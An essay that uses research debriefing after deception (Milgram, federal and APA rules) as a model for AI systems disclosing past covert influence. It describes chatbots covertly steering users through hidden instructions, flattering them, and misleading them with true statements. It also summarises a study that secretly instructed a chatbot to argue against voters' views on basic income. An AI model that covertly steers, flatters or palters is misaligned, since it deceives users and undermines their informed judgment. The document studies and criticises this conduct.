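# Debriefing after deception as a model for AI disclosure of past influence

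## What debriefing is and what research rules require

Debriefing is the step at the end of a study in which researchers tell participants what was done to them and why, and correct any false beliefs the study gave them. It matters most after deception, because participants can't consent in advance to something the researcher has hidden. The same problem now arises outside the laboratory with AI systems, which can give a person false information or steer them toward an undisclosed aim. There is no settled view on whether the person should be told afterwards. Human experimenters, by contrast, have written ethics rules on debriefing. In one famous case, a researcher appeared to debrief participants but mostly did not.

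### What Milgram told his participants

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when instructed to. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first experiment. Forty men answered an advertisement or a letter about a study of memory and learning. Each drew a slip of paper to decide whether he would be the "teacher" or the "learner", but both slips had "Teacher" written on them, and the other man was an accountant whom Milgram had trained to play the learner. The teacher read out word pairs and, for every wrong answer, pressed a switch on a fake shock machine that he had been told would shock the learner. He moved up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The learner, who felt nothing, pounded on the wall at 300 volts and went silent after 315.

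Twenty-six of the forty men continued to the last switch. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered while they did it, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter.

Milgram described what happened after the experiment in one short paragraph headed "Interview and dehoax". Dehoaxing is the part of debriefing that removes the false beliefs the deception created. He wrote that his staff interviewed each man, arranged a friendly reconciliation with the "victim" and tried to reduce any tension. Readers took this to mean that the participants learned immediately that the shocks were fake, and *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, an article in Discover magazine, still gives that account.

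Researchers who later went through Milgram's papers at Yale found that many participants had left the laboratory without a proper debriefing. The fullest account came from Gina Perry, an Australian writer who spent four years on the archive and published a book on it in 2013. Griggs and Whitehead (2015), in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, summarise her finding that this happened to roughly 600 people in conditions 1 to 18, or three quarters of all participants. Many were given a second false story instead. According to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, the staff apparently told them that the machine's makers had calibrated it for "mice and small rats", and that labels such as "Danger: Severe Shock" referred to those animals, so the learner had suffered less than he seemed to. Milgram withheld the truth because, if it got around New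 Haven, he would run out of people who could still be fooled.

Drawing on Perry's work, Brannigan (2013) reports in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that the conversation lasted about two minutes and left no room for questions. Most participants learned the full story only from a report that Milgram mailed in July 1962, almost a year late by Griggs and Whitehead's account. In the meantime, one man checked the death notices in the local newspaper to see whether he had killed the learner. Another spent the night after the experiment in a cold sweat, fearing the same thing.

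Perry could listen to recordings of only 140 of the 780 sessions, and Brannigan calls her evidence on participants' lasting distress anecdotal. The evidence on the debriefing itself is stronger, since Milgram's research assistant, Alan Elms, confirmed that most participants were not told at the time that there had been no shocks. Griggs and Whitehead, like other writers, describe the 600 as leaving in the belief that they had shocked a man, but they also report Perry's finding that only about half of the participants had fully believed in the shocks to begin with. So roughly 600 people were not properly corrected, but the number who went home still believing they had shocked someone must be smaller and is unknown.

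Milgram sent participants a follow-up questionnaire with the report that revealed the deception. In their answers, 43% said they were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. His defenders could cite these figures, but participants already knew they had hurt no one when they answered, so the figures are weak evidence of how they felt in the months before they learned the truth.

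In his 1974 book, Milgram dropped the word "dehoax" and wrote that, at the very least, every subject heard that the victim had received no dangerous electric shocks. Russell draws attention to the word "dangerous". The sentence is compatible with the story about mice and rats, but it leaves an ordinary reader thinking that every subject heard the truth. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and Milgram's account of his debriefing is an example. This matters for any scheme that relies on people reporting their own deceptions.

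### Two ways to mislead, and four jobs for a debriefing

Milgram's rigged draw, trained accomplice and fake machine are examples of active deception, in which the researcher plants a false belief. In incomplete disclosure, the researcher says nothing false but leaves out the true purpose or part of the design. Texas State University's *From Moral Principles to Ethics Codes*, a textbook chapter on research ethics, gives the example of a study in which people read a list of words to prepare for a "memory test" and assume they will have to recall the words. The test is actually about the contents of the room or what the research assistant looked like.

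The chapter counts both lies and omissions as deception, and the example shows why the two are hard to separate. "Memory test" is an accurate description that leads nearly everyone to the wrong conclusion. The difference still matters afterwards, because a researcher who lied knows which statement to correct, while one who left something out must work out what the participant inferred from the omission. An AI system's covert influence, meaning influence whose aim or method is hidden from the person influenced, can take either form.

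*Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) follows a 1977 paper by Tesch in naming three functions of debriefing: to undo harm, to educate participants and to check the method. Undoing harm consists of dehoaxing, which addresses the false belief, and desensitising, which relieves distress caused by the study or by learning of the deception. A study may require one without the other. For example, if an experiment uses sad music to put people in a sad mood without deceiving them, the researcher can desensitise them by playing something cheerful, but has no false belief to correct.

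Milgram, by contrast, staged the handshake with the learner and assured people that their behaviour was normal and understandable, but left the central falsehood in place. Unsurprisingly, this failed for the man reading the death notices, whose distress came from a belief that no one had corrected.

Education means telling participants what the study was for and what it may show, which is especially valuable when they are psychology students. The check on method serves the researcher. Milgram asked his first forty participants how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, on a scale that ran up to 14, and the average answer was 13.42. He took this as evidence that they had believed in the set-up. That is hard to reconcile with the doubts that Perry later found in the archive, and participants who have just deferred to an experimenter for an hour may not report their own scepticism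 reliably. Researchers can also ask during the debriefing whether participants now believe the correction, but they rarely do.

### The federal conditions

In the United States, the main legal rules are the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, usually called the Common Rule. They cover research that the federal government conducts, supports or regulates. Universities and hospitals that receive federal support must set up an institutional review board (IRB), which has to approve research on human beings before it starts. The board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution. The rules do not cover a company that tests persuasive messages on its own customers with no federal money or regulator involved.

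Normally researchers must explain the purpose and procedures of a study before anyone takes part. A deceptive study cannot do that honestly, so its authors have to ask the board either to waive consent or to alter it by leaving out some of the usual information. Under section 46.116(f)(3) of title 45, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the board may agree only if it finds and documents five things:

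1. The research poses no more than minimal risk, which Texas State University's chapter explains as the level of risk that healthy people meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the study uses private information or biological samples that identify people, the researchers could not practicably use them in a form that does not.
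4. The waiver or alteration will not harm the rights and welfare of the participants.
5. "Whenever appropriate", the participants or their legal representatives will receive further pertinent information after taking part.

Condition 5 is the closest thing to a debriefing requirement in 46.116, but it specifies little. The section never uses the words "deception" or "debriefing". The condition sets no deadline, doesn't define "appropriate", and doesn't mention correcting false beliefs or checking that the correction worked. One board could read it as requiring a full account the same afternoon, while another could decide that no account is appropriate.

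Most of the protection therefore has to come from the other conditions, which apply before the study begins. Milgram's experiment would surely fail condition 1, given the distress he recorded in his participants. Even a good debriefing would not change that, because condition 5 adds to the limit on risk rather than replacing it.

### The psychologists' own code

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), the professional body for psychologists in the United States, goes further. Two of its standards address deception, and Texas State University's chapter reproduces both in full.

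Under Standard 8.07, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. If they have good reason to think a study will hurt people physically or distress them severely, they may not deceive anyone about it. Psychologists who use deception must explain it to participants "as early as is feasible", preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

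Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions "of which the psychologists are aware". They may delay or withhold this information for scientific reasons, or for humane ones, since a debriefing can itself hurt people. If they do, they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. When psychologists learn that a study has harmed someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

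These standards are stricter than the federal text on timing and correction, but they allow some discretion. A researcher who shared Milgram's worry about gossip could still delay debriefing until the last participant had finished, as long as she took steps to limit harm in the meantime. She could hardly tell participants a new false story while they waited, since she would knowingly be creating a misconception. The awareness clause requires psychologists to correct the errors they know about, but does not clearly require them to look for others. This limit may matter a good deal after an incomplete disclosure, though it hardly matters after an outright lie, because the researcher knows what she said.

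The APA has been rewriting the code for years. The last comprehensive revision dates from 2002, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, with smaller amendments since. A draft of a new version, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), renumbers the two standards as 7.06 and 7.07 and keeps most of their substance, including the right to withdraw data. Some of the changes are more than editorial:

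- The outer deadline for explaining a deception becomes "immediately after data collection", and the stated preference for doing it when each person finishes disappears.
- Psychologists would correct misconceptions that participants "express". A participant who says nothing might get less than under the present wording, although the separate duty to explain the deception would still apply.
- Psychologists would have to offer information about the study's potential effects on participants, which the present standard does not name.
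- They would have to "address and report" harm as appropriate, where they now take steps to minimise it.

The draft also calls on psychologists to make reasonable efforts to ensure that technologies they help create or use, including conversational AI, adhere to the code's core principles. This is one of the draft's aspirational principles, which the APA would not enforce. A psychologist who helped design a persuasive chatbot could read it as a reason to build in some form of debriefing, though the draft does not mention debriefing by AI.

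None of it is in force yet, so Standards 8.07 and 8.08 still bind psychologists. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force in charge had received more than 2,650 comments and planned to issue another draft after working through them. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents* still listed a session on the "current draft" at the APA's August 2026 convention.

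### What a debriefing has to contain

Neither the federal rule nor the APA code provides a script for debriefing, so universities write their own. Northern Illinois University's *Guidelines for Research Involving Deception* are typical in form and state the minimum more clearly than most. A debriefing there must explain the real nature of the study, state that deception occurred, and clear up any misconceptions that resulted. It must also explain why the investigator thought deception was necessary and show the extent of the deception by comparing what participants were led to believe with what was true. Participants must be offered the chance to withdraw their data.

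The guidelines justify the offer to withdraw data on the grounds that participants in a deceptive study never gave proper consent beforehand. The offer lets them decide in retrospect whether the research may use their data, but it can't undo the experience. A man who pressed the 450-volt switch in Milgram's experiment could remove his result from the tables, but he would still have pressed it. Withdrawals can also bias the remaining sample if the people who object most are the ones who leave, though Greene and colleagues still recommend making the offer.

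Under the guidelines, participants who get a written debriefing must also have a chance to discuss the study. Researchers may not withhold information to get people to sign up. An investigator may decide that not telling a child about the deception is in the child's best interests, but must then explain that decision to the board.

Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching page built on an earlier APA code from 1982, adds that the researcher should express regret for the deception and must make a strong effort to assure the participant that this second account is complete and accurate. Participants who have just learned that the researcher misled them have good reason to wonder whether the experiment is still running. Milgram seems not to have considered this. Russell notes that people who had just been deceived might well doubt the next thing the experimenter told them, and in Milgram's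 laboratory that doubt would have been justified.

### What researchers do in practice

Research that shows people false claims about the real world, for instance about vaccines, plainly should include debriefing. Greene and colleagues studied how often it does. They searched three databases in July 2021 for articles published since 2016, screened 5,699 records and kept 346 articles.

Only 27% of these articles reported any debriefing. About 23% described a specific correction, which names each false claim and explains why it is false. The debriefing rate was higher in psychology journals, at 41%, which fits with psychology having a detailed code that many other disciplines lack.

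A paper can leave out a debriefing that took place, so Greene and colleagues wrote to the 281 corresponding authors. Of these, 87 replied, covering 97 articles. Debriefing appeared in 37.5% of those articles, but the authors said they had done it for 73%. Nobody checked their answers, and the respondents were probably a conscientious group, since their articles mentioned debriefing more often than the full set did. The true rate for the field most likely lies between 27% and 73%.

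The low figure is also not a simple count of broken rules. About 40% of the articles were surveys in which people read a list of common myths and said which ones they believed. Judging by the emails that Greene and colleagues received, the researchers who ran them often did not think they were exposing anyone to misinformation, so they saw nothing to correct. Greene and colleagues disagree, because an uncorrected false claim on a university's questionnaire can gain some of the university's credibility.

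Greene and colleagues give more concrete recommendations than the rules do. They say researchers should list every false claim that a participant saw and, if possible, explain why it is false. Researchers should leave out claims the participant did not see, because a standard sheet full of unfamiliar items can make people distrust the whole debriefing. They should also test understanding, for example with a multiple-choice question. People who drop out partway through should get the debriefing too, through a link sent later or an exit button that leads to it. Greene and colleagues also reject three common reasons for skipping the debriefing: that participants may be upset, that they may not like being told what is true, and that they may talk to future participants, which was Milgram's reason.

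The least common practice was checking whether the debriefing had worked. Only one of the 346 articles, a 2020 study by Murphy and colleagues, reported measuring this, and it was also the only one to report asking participants for consent again once they knew the truth. Among the authors who answered the survey, 7% said they had asked for consent again and 4% said they had measured the debriefing's effect.

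## When an AI system should disclose past influence

Retrospective disclosure means telling a person after the fact that an AI system influenced them, how, and toward what. A psychologist who deceives participants knows when she owes them a debriefing, because she designed the study and knows what she hid. An AI system answers questions continually, with no end of a study to prompt a debriefing, and many of its answers change what somebody believes. Anyone who wants retrospective disclosure from AI systems first has to decide which of those changes count.

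### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

Informing someone means giving them facts to use as they like, while persuading them means steering them toward a particular belief or action. A chatbot that lists the afternoon trains without favouring any of them is informing a traveller. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that gives the listener a false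 belief, but other kinds don't require one. For example, a man who uses his sister's guilt to get her to lend him money may leave her with no false belief.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. Chatbot answers can also mix the two, so it often makes more sense to ask which part of an answer was manipulative than to label the whole answer.

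These definitions describe outputs. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) address the harder question of how to recognise manipulation that no designer intended. They find that existing definitions draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the training set-up and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the person's beliefs or preferences, to the reward. A recommender system that maximises viewing over many weeks has such a path, since viewers with more predictable tastes are easier to keep watching. But a system may have this incentive without acting on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating internet text, and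 researchers wouldn't discover those habits by looking at the training objective alone.

To assess intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One definition they review, which Ashton adapted from criminal law, requires that the system had other actions open to it, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because nobody can directly observe what the model expects to happen.

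Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If people know about the influence and genuinely agree to it, they are open to persuasion. If they know about it and don't agree, it is coercion. It is less clear what exactly has to be hidden. A person may not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that a system is operating.

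Judging whether an AI system harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult because people change their minds anyway. The effect of a news recommender, for example, depends on whether it is compared with a random feed, a chronological feed or a competitor's. Whether it is harmful to move readers to the left or the right is also a political judgement.

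Of the four, covertness matters most for disclosure because it is the one that disclosure directly removes. Incentive and intent matter more for deciding who is to blame, and harm matters more for deciding how much repair the person needs.

### The argument by premise

The case for borrowing the duty to debrief from research ethics runs as follows:

1. Someone who deceives a person owes that person the truth once the reason for hiding it has lapsed.
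2. Covert influence by an AI system leaves users in the same position as deceived participants.
3. The system, or the company that operates it, can tell them.
4. So the system or the company should tell them.

The best support for premise 1 is Miller, Gluck and Wendler's *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008). They treat debriefing as a way for researchers to answer for the "prima facie" wrong of deception, a wrong that good reasons can outweigh but do not erase. On their account, researchers must explain the deception and why they used it, apologise, and let participants withdraw their data. *Moral accountability and debriefing* (2008), a reply in the same journal issue, contrasts this with the standard view, on which debriefing discloses the deception and helps researchers find and reduce any harm it did.

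The two views differ on deceptions that do no harm. Suppose a chatbot lies to a customer about a rival's product and the customer, who was never going to buy it, forgets the remark. The company has almost nothing to repair if debriefing exists only to repair harm, but it still owes the customer an explanation if debriefing exists to answer for a wrong. *How to save honesty in human subject research* (2024), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, supports the second view. It defends a right not to be deceived, which a researcher can disrespect even if the participant never notices, or finds out and doesn't mind.

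Readers who accept such a right can accept premise 1 as it stands, but those who count only consequences need evidence that disclosure does people some good. Without that evidence, they would be guessing that the premise is true.

Read literally, the phrase "once the reason for hiding it has lapsed" in premise 1 would let a company that hides a sponsor wait forever to disclose it, because the company's reason is commercial and never lapses. In research, by contrast, the usual reason is that participants who know the purpose of a study behave differently, and that reason lapses when the data are in. The sensible reading is that only a reason good enough to justify the deception can justify a delay, so a company that had no good reason to deceive owes the truth immediately.

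### Where the comparison strains

A review board has to approve deceptive research beforehand, and *Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013) points out that regulators require the deception to be necessary and justified whether or not a debriefing follows. A company that covertly steers its users usually hasn't passed any such test. If debriefing alone made deceptive research acceptable, applying the same standard to AI would let companies deceive users as long as they explained it later.

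The reply is that premise 1 describes a duty to repair a wrong, which doesn't permit the wrong. A driver who dents a parked car has to leave a note, but that doesn't make it acceptable to dent cars. The objection does show why disclosure should come on top of whatever penalty the deception deserves. If regulators treated a late notice as settling the matter, an operator could steer voters until polling day, admit it the following week, and avoid any penalty.

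Chatbot users also differ from study participants in what they have consented to. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed that researchers tell people before they enrol that a study will use deception, without saying what the deception is. He called this "second order consent". Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice has given no such consent. This weakens any permission to deceive her and, if anything, gives her a stronger claim than a participant's to be told about it.

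Premise 2 may also cover too much. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some are useful only because they do. Their example is a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more. If AI systems had to disclose every influence, users would get a notice after every answer and would soon stop reading the notices.

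Restricting the duty to covert influence still leaves it too broad, because nobody is fully aware of how word order, tone and omission affect them. The duty also needs a threshold of importance, and a reasonable one is whether knowing the hidden fact would have led a reasonable person to give the output a different weight. Under this test, a tutor would not have to disclose the influence of the order in which it presents fractions, but it would have to disclose that the tutoring company is paid for every pupil who signs up for extra lessons.

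A model may also mislead people without intending to, whereas Milgram knew that the shocks were fake. Carroll and colleagues describe how this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which human ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. The method rewards answers that people approve of, and an authoritative tone can lead people to approve of a wrong answer. It seems odd to demand a confession from a system that did not intend to mislead anyone.

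In many cases, however, a person intended the influence. If a company writes a hidden instruction telling its chatbot to promote a product, nobody has to settle whether the chatbot intended anything. Where no one intended the effect, the user still holds a belief based on something she can't see and therefore can't discount, but the disclosure would be different. It would be appropriate to state plainly, with examples, that the system's answers on a subject leaned one way, but not to apologize for lying.

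The most troubling objection is that an admission can itself persuade. A chatbot that admits a small manipulation may look unusually honest, so users may trust its next recommendation more. A user who learns that a system pushed her toward a policy may turn against the policy more than the evidence warrants. Carroll and colleagues add that measuring influence has a related problem, because asking people whether a system changed them can nudge them into answering yes. A notice telling users that their minds were changed could similarly convince people whose minds did not change.

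The risk that a disclosure will persuade the user again is a good reason to word it carefully, but a weak reason to withhold it, since silence leaves the original influence in place. The safest notice reports what the system said and under what instruction. The user can check "In three conversations in March, our assistant argued against this policy because we told it to" against her chat history, whereas "Our assistant changed your mind" is a guess. The risk of renewed persuasion is also one reason to hesitate over letting the chatbot make the disclosure itself.

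Premise 3 holds for only some influence. An operator who wrote a hidden instruction knows what it was and can search the logs for the conversations it affected. But when a slant comes from training, perhaps nobody knows about it. A duty to disclose can't cover influence that no one could discover, but limiting it to what operators already know would reward those who avoid looking. The awareness clause in the psychologists' code has this weakness. Companies that have the logs should have to disclose what they could find with reasonable effort.

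### Hidden influence and large influence

The remaining question is whether an AI system should have to disclose past influence because it was hidden or because it was large. Hidden influence can have little effect, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers built a chatbot platform, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a secret instruction, under the heading "Private confidential goals", telling the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where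 the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction for eight weeks. One of these groups had 632 members, and its closing survey also included one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change the person's view. About four in five members of that group answered the survey.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. When they consented, they learned that they might encounter persuasive information, so they were better informed than ordinary customers would be.

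| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden argument's effect on attitudes only just passed the researchers' one-sided significance test, and the 1-point shift in support is indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because the subject rarely came up. Although the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page halfway through to create more openings, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. But even among people who did receive the hidden argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations,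 about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

If a large effect were the trigger for disclosure, the people who had the open conversation would be told about something they had just watched happen, and the covert group would be told nothing, which seems backwards. A rule based on effect size would also be impossible to apply to individuals. Velez and colleagues could measure the shift only by comparing group averages, so no one can say whether a particular voter in Florida would have thought differently without the chatbot.

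Hidden influence is easier to establish because the instruction exists in writing and the logs contain the conversations in which the chatbot acted on it. Roughly 850 people in the covert group had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, and in a commercial setting they would be the first people to tell. The others have no slanted argument to reconsider, but they might well want to know about the secret instruction before they keep using the assistant. Asking the chatbot might not have revealed it, since DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, kept its instructions confidential when asked in the researchers' simulated tests.

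The covert group did sense a little of what was going on. They rated the platform as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But a vague suspicion is a poor substitute for disclosure, because the user still doesn't know which subject was slanted or in which direction.

The size of an effect still affects how much the operator has to do. A notice may be enough for a trivial effect, while a large one may call for detailed correction and some way of reversing decisions. But a small average effect does not make covert influence harmless. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election, and a rule requiring disclosure only of large effects would exempt an operator that has small effects on many users.

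Hidden influence can be stronger than it was in this experiment, where the instruction was deliberately restrained and concerned one policy. In a separate test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, after secretly assigning some of them to a version that was more positive about social media. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues regard the test as closer to an open conversation, because they chose the topic and directed people to it. But participants knew only the topic and weren't told about the slant, which is probably how a biased product would work in practice. It is unknown how long the effect of the eight-week treatment lasts, because the researchers cancelled the follow-up survey when the first result was so small.

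### Six cases

With the objections taken into account, the argument yields a usable test. An operator or its system should tell people about past influence if:

- the system misled them, or served an aim they did not know about;
- knowing this would have led a reasonable person to weigh the output differently; and
- they had not already agreed to it.

Hidden sponsorship is the easiest case. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a novel because the publisher pays for the placement. Researchers have tested this arrangement with sponsored books. The buyer didn't know about the payment, would have trusted the recommendation less if she had, and never agreed to the arrangement. The assistant should tell her even if the novel is good. Advertising itself is not the problem. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission considers using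 AI to personalise advertisements "not inherently manipulative", as long as it avoids techniques that subvert people's autonomy. If the assistant had labelled the recommendation as sponsored at the time, it would have had nothing to disclose later.

Whether an AI system should disclose past flattery depends on what the person was going to do with it. Telling a user that she has asked a great question misleads her about very little, but praising her plan to leave her job and open a café when the figures don't add up could lead her into a serious mistake. One way to check whether the praise was inflated is to give the same model the plan as a stranger's work and ask for a frank review. If that review is much worse, the praise probably misrepresented the plan, and the user should get the frank review and an explanation of why the first answer was so warm, even without evidence that the model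 was trying to please her.

Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, passes the test as clearly as lying does. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) makes the same point about political chatbots: "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Paltering is hard to correct because there is no false sentence to retract. The correction has to supply what was missing, which in the plane example is how rarely planes crash, and say that the selection was one-sided. A check that looked only for false statements would miss Milgram's sentence about "dangerous" shocks.

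An honest argument that changes a user's mind requires no disclosure, however large the change, because the user saw the reasons and could judge them. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion can still lead to harm, as when someone follows good advice about nutritious food and serves it to a child with an allergy no one knew about. That risk is a reason to be careful with advice, but it doesn't call for disclosure, because nothing was hidden from the user.

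This exemption may not hold if an operator told the chatbot which side to take, because the user may have mistaken an assigned position for the chatbot's own assessment, and that would matter to most people. The argument also has to be accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a study that checked nearly half a million claims made by chatbots. Arguments dense with facts and evidence persuaded people most, but they tended to become less accurate as they became denser.

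A good-faith error calls only for ordinary correction. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a visa application because its information is out of date. There is no hidden aim, and by the usual definition no deception, since that requires an intention to create a belief the speaker thinks false. If the operator or the system discovers the mistake, the user should get the right deadline, but the correction needs no account of motives or apology for deceit. Presenting it as a confession could make an honest system look manipulative. However, a company that trains a model to be as persuasive as possible, knowing that accuracy suffers, can't claim that all the resulting errors were made in good faith.

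In agreed role play, the user has asked for the false statements, so no disclosure is due for anything inside the agreement. Someone who practises spotting fraud with a chatbot playing a con artist wants it to lie convincingly. According to the Blog of the APA, Wendler and Miller think a person can be deceived while knowing that deception is coming, and the fraud exercise looks like an everyday example. Disclosure becomes due if the influence reaches beyond the story, because the user did not agree to that. For instance, a company might have a companion character plead with a lonely user not to leave, as a sales technique to stop him cancelling his subscription.

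### What developers and European law now require

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid even white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements (paltering), but exempts role play that the user has set up. It also offers a rule of thumb, close to the test above, that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. That rule applies while the influence is happening. The closest Anthropic comes to requiring disclosure afterwards is telling Claude to report rogue behaviour, including its own, to the people it answers to, even if they haven't asked. This instruction is aimed at AI systems that slip out of human control, so it does not clearly cover a flattering review of a café plan.

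OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the list thezvi reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Read literally, that would have discouraged honest argument too. OpenAI has since narrowed it to "avoiding steering users with an agenda". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

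Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults in OpenAI's models that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI reasons that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. This leaves a gap when other companies build on the models, because a developer who writes such an instruction knows about the change, but the user may never see it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) goes further than Anthropic's constitution on disclosure after the fact. Under its honesty principle, a model should be open with the user if its outputs have gone against its instructions or training or had other surprising consequences, and should take responsibility and apologise where appropriate. An explanation and an apology are two of the three things that Miller, Gluck and Wendler ask of researchers. However, the principle depends on the model recognising what it did, and it fits badly with covert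 influence that a developer ordered, because the model was then following its instructions. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that all of these conditions must be met at once, and its examples include chatbots that promote self-harm.

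Legislators added the words "or the effect" while drafting the EU AI Act so that its ban would cover unintended distortions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This addresses the worry about machines without intent. The Commission's guidelines, as DLA Piper summarises them, likewise do not require human intent to deceive. They also describe lawful persuasion as an appeal to reason and emotion that explains the system's objectives and functioning, which comes close to making openness the test of whether persuasion is lawful.

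The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases above. A sponsored novel would fall outside the ban, and a hidden instruction that moved opinion on basic income by a twentieth of a point probably would too. Article 5 also creates no duty to inform the people affected afterward. It became enforceable in August 2025, and when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the first year of the prohibitions, no authority had announced any enforcement action.

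Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a different kind of transparency. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Companies that use AI to publish deepfakes, or unreviewed text on matters of public interest, must label them. People must receive all this information by their first interaction or exposure. A chatbot with the secret instruction from Velez and colleagues' experiment could satisfy the rule by announcing only that it was a chatbot.

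The AI Act requires companies that use AI to read people's emotions to tell those people, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the companies need not reveal the system's purpose. The Commission approved the content of detailed guidance on the whole article in July 2026, but its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says that the guidance applies only once the Commission has formally adopted it in every language.

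Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission encourages companies to retroactively label content that AI systems generated before August 2026 where they can, but the law does not require it.

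## Why false beliefs can survive a debriefing

Psychologists have tested since the 1960s whether debriefing people after a deception removes the false beliefs it caused, and often it does not. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that most of the early studies found that standard debriefings did not completely correct the effects of a manipulation. One reason is belief perseverance, in which people keep a belief even after learning that the evidence behind it was worthless. Users may likewise keep the beliefs that a hidden influence gave them after a company discloses it.

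### The suicide-note experiments

The classic demonstration comes from Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Each participant tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. She believed that the task measured her social sensitivity and empathy.
2. The experimenter told her that she had done well or badly. The researchers had fixed these results in advance and assigned them at random, so her answers made no difference.
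3. The researchers then told her exactly that.
4. She predicted how well she would do on the task in future and rated her own ability.

Even though they understood and accepted the debriefing, the women who had heard that they did well still rated themselves higher than those who had heard that they did badly. Chance alone had decided who "succeeded" and who "failed", so the two groups should have rated themselves about equally once they knew the truth.

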